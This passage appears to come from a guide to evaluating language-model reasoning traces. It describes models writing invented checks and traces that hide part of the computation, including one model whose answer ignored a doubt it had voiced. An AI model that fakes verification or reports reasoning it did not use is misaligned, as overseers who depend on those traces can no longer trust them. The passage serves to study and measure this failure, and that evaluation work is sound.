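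The reader should mark invented checks in the reasoning without knowing whether the answer was right or how much effort the model used. The evaluator can then compare how often these checks appear in the reasoning for right and wrong answers. If they are equally common in both, they are little use as a warning that an answer is wrong. Longer reasoning has more room for invented checks, so the evaluator should count them per thousand tokens as well as per answer.

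A reasoning trace is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning. Models can also gain accuracy from filler text, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did from a repeated "Let me think.", so the written reasoning may not show all of the computation. A model can express a doubt in its reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't reflect it, as happened on the ladder question.

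A reasoning trace without invented checks is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because a model trained to stop inventing checks might still guess just as often. An evaluator could tell whether it does by counting its right, wrong and abstained answers.
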